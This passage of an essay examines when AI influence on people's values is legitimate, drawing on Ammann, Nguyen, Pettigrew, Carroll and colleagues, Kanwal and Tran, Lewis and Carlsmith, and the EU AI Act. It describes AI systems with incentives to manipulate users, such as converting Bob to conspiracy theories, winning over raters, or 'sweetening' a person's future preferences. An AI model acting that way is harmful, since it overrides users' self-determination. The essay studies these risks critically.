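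### Whether the person steered the change

Ammann judges value change by self-determination. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person causes it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first few meetings, but the cult then weakened her ability to judge what was happening to her.

Many cases fall in between. Ammann's third character, Finley, has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing him videos about it. Within weeks he is obsessed. Nobody forced him, but he wasn't looking for a new interest, and the company that chose the videos wanted his attention. Any change in Marta's views on crime would resemble Daniel's if she asked her assistant to challenge them, and Finley's if the assistant picked alarming stories because she kept reading them.

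An advantage of the test is that people can apply it without first settling which values are correct. But one reader of Ammann's essays objects that people can reasonably accept a change they can't interrupt, just as they might cross a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann sees the appeal of this, but would still refuse to press a button that made everyone peaceful unless people could back out. She accepts that her test will sometimes rule out good changes, but thinks dropping it would risk much worse ones.

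The test also works less well at the material level. If Marta loses her job to software and comes to care more about security, she didn't choose the change and can't easily stop it. Yet bereavement, illness and recessions have always changed people in this way, and few would compare that to the influence of a cult. Elsa's case seems different because somebody worked around her judgement. Marta's job loss may still be unfair for other reasons, such as her having had no say in it.

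### Preventing a change people would have chosen

Ammann thinks AI could also do wrong by preventing legitimate change. A society that stopped people like Daniel from exploring new interests would restrict their freedom even if it didn't change their existing values. She borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds.

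Her main example of how this could happen comes from *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. It describes a holiday on which two friends, John and Shelley, refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. The step count was clearer than anything else they cared about, and they had probably never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

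Nguyen defines value capture as a process that begins with a person whose values are rich or still unformed. She encounters a simpler version of them in her surroundings, often a number, and this version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life. He cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Applicants used to compare schools' missions and think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most applicants seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked one.

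Value collapse may follow. Values direct attention, so a person with a very narrow goal stops noticing things outside it, including experiences that might have changed her mind. An abstract in UBC Philosophy's *Colloquia 2020* (2020) describes such people as cut off from what "might help their values continue to evolve". Suppose Marta's doorbell app rated her street's safety from 0 to 100. If she began to judge the street by that number, she might stop noticing whether neighbours helped one another, and so never find out that she missed that help.

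Value collapse is a problem for Ammann's test. John and Shelley bought their Fitbits freely and could take them off at any time, so they appear to have steered the change themselves. But being able to stop doesn't help someone much if they no longer notice reasons to stop. Nguyen instead suggests treating a number as a stand-in for a richer goal and regularly checking whether it still serves that goal. A walker might ask every few months whether counting steps has made her feel any better.

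Ammann expects AI to make the problem worse by pursuing explicit goals more thoroughly and in more areas of life. A recruiter reading applications may realize that the firm needs a kind of person it hadn't considered, but a program that scores applications against fixed criteria will pass over such people every time. This is a forecast, and the research on law schools shows only that a ranking can come to determine people's choices, not that they lost the ability to revise their values. Ammann also says that explicit measures tend to narrow attention but don't have to.

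### Approval beforehand, afterwards and on reflection

Instead of examining how a change happened, one could ask whether the person approves of it. The answer depends on when she is asked.

Requiring approval beforehand would protect Elsa, who presumably wouldn't have agreed to the drugs. But the person deciding may not understand what she is accepting or refusing, as the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Having a child can do both. Paul's more fanciful example is becoming a vampire. A human can't know what being a vampire is like, so she can't work out in advance whether she would enjoy it.

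A person's later approval of a value change doesn't show that the change was acceptable, because the change itself may have produced the approval. In the vampire case, all the person's friends have already become vampires and say they love it, but they are now judging by vampires' values. Elsa may be just as grateful to her cult. If later approval were enough, any manipulation would be acceptable as long as it was thorough enough to make the victim glad of it.

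Approval on reflection means what a person would approve of if she were well informed and had thought carefully. This standard handles Elsa's case better, because an informed Elsa would know about the drugs. But someone still has to decide which version of the person does the reflecting. A woman without children might conclude after long thought that she values her independence most, but if she were a mother, equally careful thought might lead her to put her family first. Neither conclusion has to be a mistake. Imagining her with the experience of motherhood doesn't solve the problem, because motherhood may already have changed her values.

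In practice it is also hard to tell reflection from mere change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences shift over time in different ways, some of which may be reconsideration. An AI system should probably follow a person's later answers if they are more considered, but perhaps keep to the earlier ones if the person has stopped weighing all the information. It may not be able to tell which has happened from the answers alone.

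### Giving every self a vote

Richard Pettigrew's rule, from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives weight to a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose Marta can either stay a bookkeeper or join the police, and expects police work to make her care more about order. Her present self scores bookkeeping 7 and police work 4. Her future self would score bookkeeping 7 if she stayed, and police work 9 if she joined. If *w* is the weight of the future self and the past is left out, then

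value of joining the police = 4 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 4 + 5*w*

This is greater than 7 when *w* is above 0.6, so she should join if her future self gets more than 60 percent of the weight. With equal weights, she should stay a bookkeeper.

The rule gives neither self a veto, which avoids the worst results of asking only one of them. But the outcome depends on the weights, and it is debatable whether two selves with different values use the same scale. Another risk is that an AI applying the rule for someone could raise the total by making the future self easier to please. If training could make Marta's future self score police work at 20, joining would win with equal weights, by 12 to 7. One proposal for building AI on Pettigrew's rule would penalise this kind of "utility sweetening".

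### The same standards as goals for an AI

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turned such standards into goals an AI could pursue and worked out what the AI would then do. Let *R*(*θ*, *a*) be the score that a person in state of mind *θ* gives to the AI's action *a*. The AI's actions can change *θ*, so the person may score the same action differently later.

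In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at +100. The table gives the total score for showing them three rounds in a row, with doing nothing scored as 0.

| Standard | What the AI adds up over the rounds *t* | Total for showing them |
|---|---|---|
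| Approval beforehand | *R*(*θ*(start), *a*(*t*)) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Approval at each moment | *R*(*θ*(*t*), *a*(*t*)) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Approval afterwards | *R*(*θ*(end), *a*(*t*)) | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |
| Approval on reflection | *R*(*θ*(ideal), *a*(*t*)) | −300 or +300, depending on which Bob is the ideal |

An AI that seeks approval at each moment will convert Bob if it has at least three rounds, while one that seeks approval afterwards will convert him even in a single round. Carroll and colleagues think common training methods resemble these two goals. Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement add up clicks as they happen. Many chatbots learn from people who judge a reply after reading it, which rewards replies that win the reader over.

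Requiring Bob's approval beforehand protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he already believes the theories, the AI will keep showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it will try to convince him again. Requiring prior approval can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

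Making the AI optimize only for immediate reward doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence. It would stop the AI from converting Bob to gain reward in later rounds, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that optimizes for later rewards has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

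The numbers also don't capture the difference between Daniel's case and Elsa's. If the conspiracy theories were instead concerts that bored Daniel at first and delighted him later, the sums would be identical, but most people would want the AI to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the mathematical form of a case may not determine which influence is desirable. To tell the cases apart, the model would need to record how the change came about, for example whether Daniel asked for it.

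Their own proposal avoids choosing between selves. It permits a course of action *π* only if

*EU*(*θ*, *π*) ≥ *EU*(*θ*, inaction) for every state of mind *θ* the person could reach

where *EU* is the expected total score. Among the permitted courses, the AI then picks one that no other improves on for some selves without making it worse for others. This rules out converting Bob, because his sceptical self would object. It would allow a tutor whose pupils were glad of the lessons both before and after.

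The drawback is that a single objecting self can veto anything. A therapy chatbot might have to stay silent because the patient, at his lowest, wanted to be left alone. The selves with a veto also include any that the AI could produce. A more persuasive AI could produce a wider range of them, so it might be allowed to do less. In the Bob example and several others, the only permitted course is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept very cautious systems or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable.

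### A limit on influence, and what it would allow

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and propose to limit how much. Their "bounded influence" constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy *π* with what they would have been under a baseline policy *π*₀, such as minimal intervention:

Δ(*t*) = distance between expected *θ*(*t*) under *π* and expected *θ*(*t*) under *π*₀

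Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

*B* limits the total divergence. Kanwal and Tran describe *δ* as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at each step, regardless of how quickly the gap opened.

Suppose Marta's concern for safety would stay at 0 without her assistant, and a regulator sets *δ* at 0.5 and *B* at 3 over twelve months. The table compares three ways the assistant might change her.

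| Change in Marta | Largest gap | Total over 12 months | Largest change in one month | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.5 at once, stays for six months, then returns to 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Rises by 0.05 every month | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.05 | No |
| Rises to 0.2 at once and stays there | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | Yes |

The rule allows the sudden jump and forbids the gradual rise, which is the reverse of what a speed limit should do. A third condition would fix this by limiting how much the gap can change from one month to the next, say to 0.1. The other two conditions would still be needed, because a gap that grew by 0.05 a month would always satisfy the third, yet would grow by 6 in ten years.

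A different problem with a fixed budget is that any lasting influence will eventually exceed it, including influence the person asked for. Marta's lasting change of 0.2 is acceptable over twelve months but exceeds the budget in the sixteenth, although nothing new has happened to her. An AI music teacher that helped Daniel to love jazz for the rest of his life would exceed the budget too. So the constraint can show that an AI has changed someone a great deal, which is a good reason to investigate, but Ammann's questions about how the change happened would still need answers.

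The constraint also compares averages, so an assistant that was equally likely to make Marta much more or much less concerned about safety would have an expected effect of zero and pass. Measuring the typical size of the shift, whatever its direction, would detect such shifts.

Kanwal and Tran combine bounded influence with other conditions. Two of these are that the AI should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, and that people should be able to endorse the outcome at the end. The condition on errors helps against an assistant that misleads Marta about burglaries. The condition on endorsement has the same weakness as any approval given afterwards, since a thoroughly converted person will approve.

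### Choosing the baseline

What this constraint allows depends on the baseline. The baseline could be Marta without an assistant, Marta advised by a person, or someone who lived before AI assistants existed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education, where the purpose is to change the pupil.

A baseline without the assistant may already include the influence of other AI systems. If all Marta's neighbours use assistants that have raised their concern for safety to 0.4, she might drift to 0.4 by talking to her neighbours. Her own assistant could then take her to 0.9 while staying within the cap of 0.5. A company could also reset the baseline with each new product by measuring change from the day of release. Ten releases that each moved users by the full 0.5 would move them by 5 points in total without breaking the rule.

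Kanwal and Tran concede that using no intervention as the baseline fails where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A gambler whose habit is getting worse may need a large divergence from that course. The regulator then has to decide which courses are harmful enough to interrupt, which is the kind of value judgement the constraint seemed to avoid.

Nobody can observe what Marta would have valued without the assistant. A company could estimate it by withholding a feature from randomly chosen users and surveying both groups for years. This is feasible for a single product, but the comparison group would still live among people who used the feature.

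### The case against freezing values

Tomašev and colleagues argue against holding AI to the values people have today, because the world changes and values need to adapt to it. In their coupled model, assistants that held people to their past values left them further behind a changing world. Recovery from sudden changes slowed sharply when, in each round, the assistant moved people more than about 25 percent of the way toward its picture of them but updated that picture by less than 10 percent.

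They add a philosophical argument, drawn from Paul, that an assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which values often change. For example, someone whose assistant planned his life around his dislike of children might never find out what he would have felt as a father.

This is a good argument against making today's values permanent, but a weaker one against slowing change, because people may need time to find out whether the world is moving in a direction worth following.

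A limit on influence need not freeze anything, because the baseline can move. It would also restrict an assistant that held people back. In the model's usual settings, the world moves by 0.002 units a round, so an assistant that causes 20 rounds of extra lag creates a gap of 0.04. That gap would never reach the cap of 0.5, but it would use up a total budget of 3 in about 75 rounds. The total budget is more useful than the cap in this respect, because it also detects Ammann's second kind of wrong, the prevention of change that would otherwise have happened.

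### Power over people who come later

Someone has to choose the baseline, the weights or the ideal self, and that person gains influence over everyone to whom the AI applies them. C. S. Lewis described the general danger in *The Abolition of Man* (1943): "Each new power won by man is a power over man as well." People who learn to control nature can use what they have learned on other people, and each generation can use it on the next. If one generation learned to shape human nature completely, a small group of "conditioners" within it would decide what all later generations valued.

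Lewis did not object to teaching values. He compared acceptable teaching to birds teaching their young to fly, and the kind he opposed to a poultry-keeper raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. A teacher who believes in an objective moral law obeys the same law she passes on. The conditioners would regard morality as something they manufacture, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them. Lewis concluded that without belief in objective value, all rule over others becomes tyranny.

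The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the danger is real but Lewis's conclusion is too broad. If Lewis were right, every parent, friend and artist who influenced someone's values in a world without an objective moral law would be a tyrant. The unpleasantness of such a world also doesn't show that the moral law exists.

Carlsmith also separates changing a person from creating one. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and would be glad to exist. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain until she wants what Bob wants. Bob is no less free even if someone foresaw his choices, as long as he still makes up his own mind.

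The distinction weakens Lewis's argument about distant generations, but it doesn't excuse a company that changes the values of its existing users, who are in Alice's position. Carlsmith also doesn't think it makes every choice about future people acceptable. For example, a dictator could fill the world with contented copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Children are a hard case because a small child has few settled values to respect, and her parents can't avoid helping to form her values.

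For people who already exist, Carlsmith relies on ordinary norms that don't require an objective moral law. It matters whether they consent, understand what they are getting into, and can leave, and also how the influence works. He would be happy for someone to change his moral views with a thought experiment, but not by adjusting his neurons directly. These norms overlap a good deal with Ammann's test, and they have exceptions. Carlsmith thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that permanently made him kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. The justification is that the man is about to commit murder, and merely having unusual values would not be enough.

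These replies don't resolve Lewis's worry that a few people would decide the values of many. Carlsmith points out that even if the whole world voted on the values of the future, the voters would be a tiny minority of the people affected. He recommends that humanity become much wiser before making any choice it can't reverse. But he doesn't think leaving the matter to chance is automatically better, since natural selection and accident aren't guided by concern for anyone's welfare.

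### What the European ban reaches

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law against objectionable influence by AI. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if people then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

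The law resembles Ammann's test in that both depend on how the influence worked, and a company can break the law without intending harm. But the law protects decisions and doesn't mention values. The table applies it to examples at each level. The results are guesses, because much depends on how courts interpret "manipulative" and "significant".

| Level | What the ban probably covers | What it probably misses |
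|---|---|---|
| Material | A companion chatbot that deceives a lonely user into handing over her savings | Software that takes over Marta's job; a companion that gradually makes friends seem demanding |
| Interface | A chatbot that secretly steers a sick person away from treatment | A feed that slightly shifts political priorities; a writing assistant that slants essays on the death penalty |
| Perceptual | Glasses that insert a fake threat so that the wearer buys something ruinous | Glasses that hide homeless people because the wearer asked them to; honest but inaccurate alerts |

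At the material level, most change involves no deceptive technique, so the ban rarely applies. At the interface level, the technique may well be covert, as it was in the writing experiments, but it would be hard to prove that a slightly different opinion was a significant harm. Under the law's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are also not in themselves harmful manipulation, which protects much ordinary persuasion.

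The perceptual cases are harder to classify. Someone who sets her own glasses to hide homeless people has not been deceived, even if she later votes to close their shelter. The law counts harm to others, so the shelter residents' loss could matter, but only if the glasses also used a forbidden technique. For brain stimulators, the law's preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, and neural data laws protect only recordings of brain activity.

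The requirement of a decision and a harm is especially hard to meet when change is slow. If an assistant shifts Marta's priorities a little each week for ten years, there may be no single decision she would have refused to make, and by the end she may not think she was harmed. The preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, but in connection with the ban on exploiting vulnerable people. The Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation also don't address an assistant that keeps people as they are, because someone who never develops a new interest has made no distorted decision that a court could examine.
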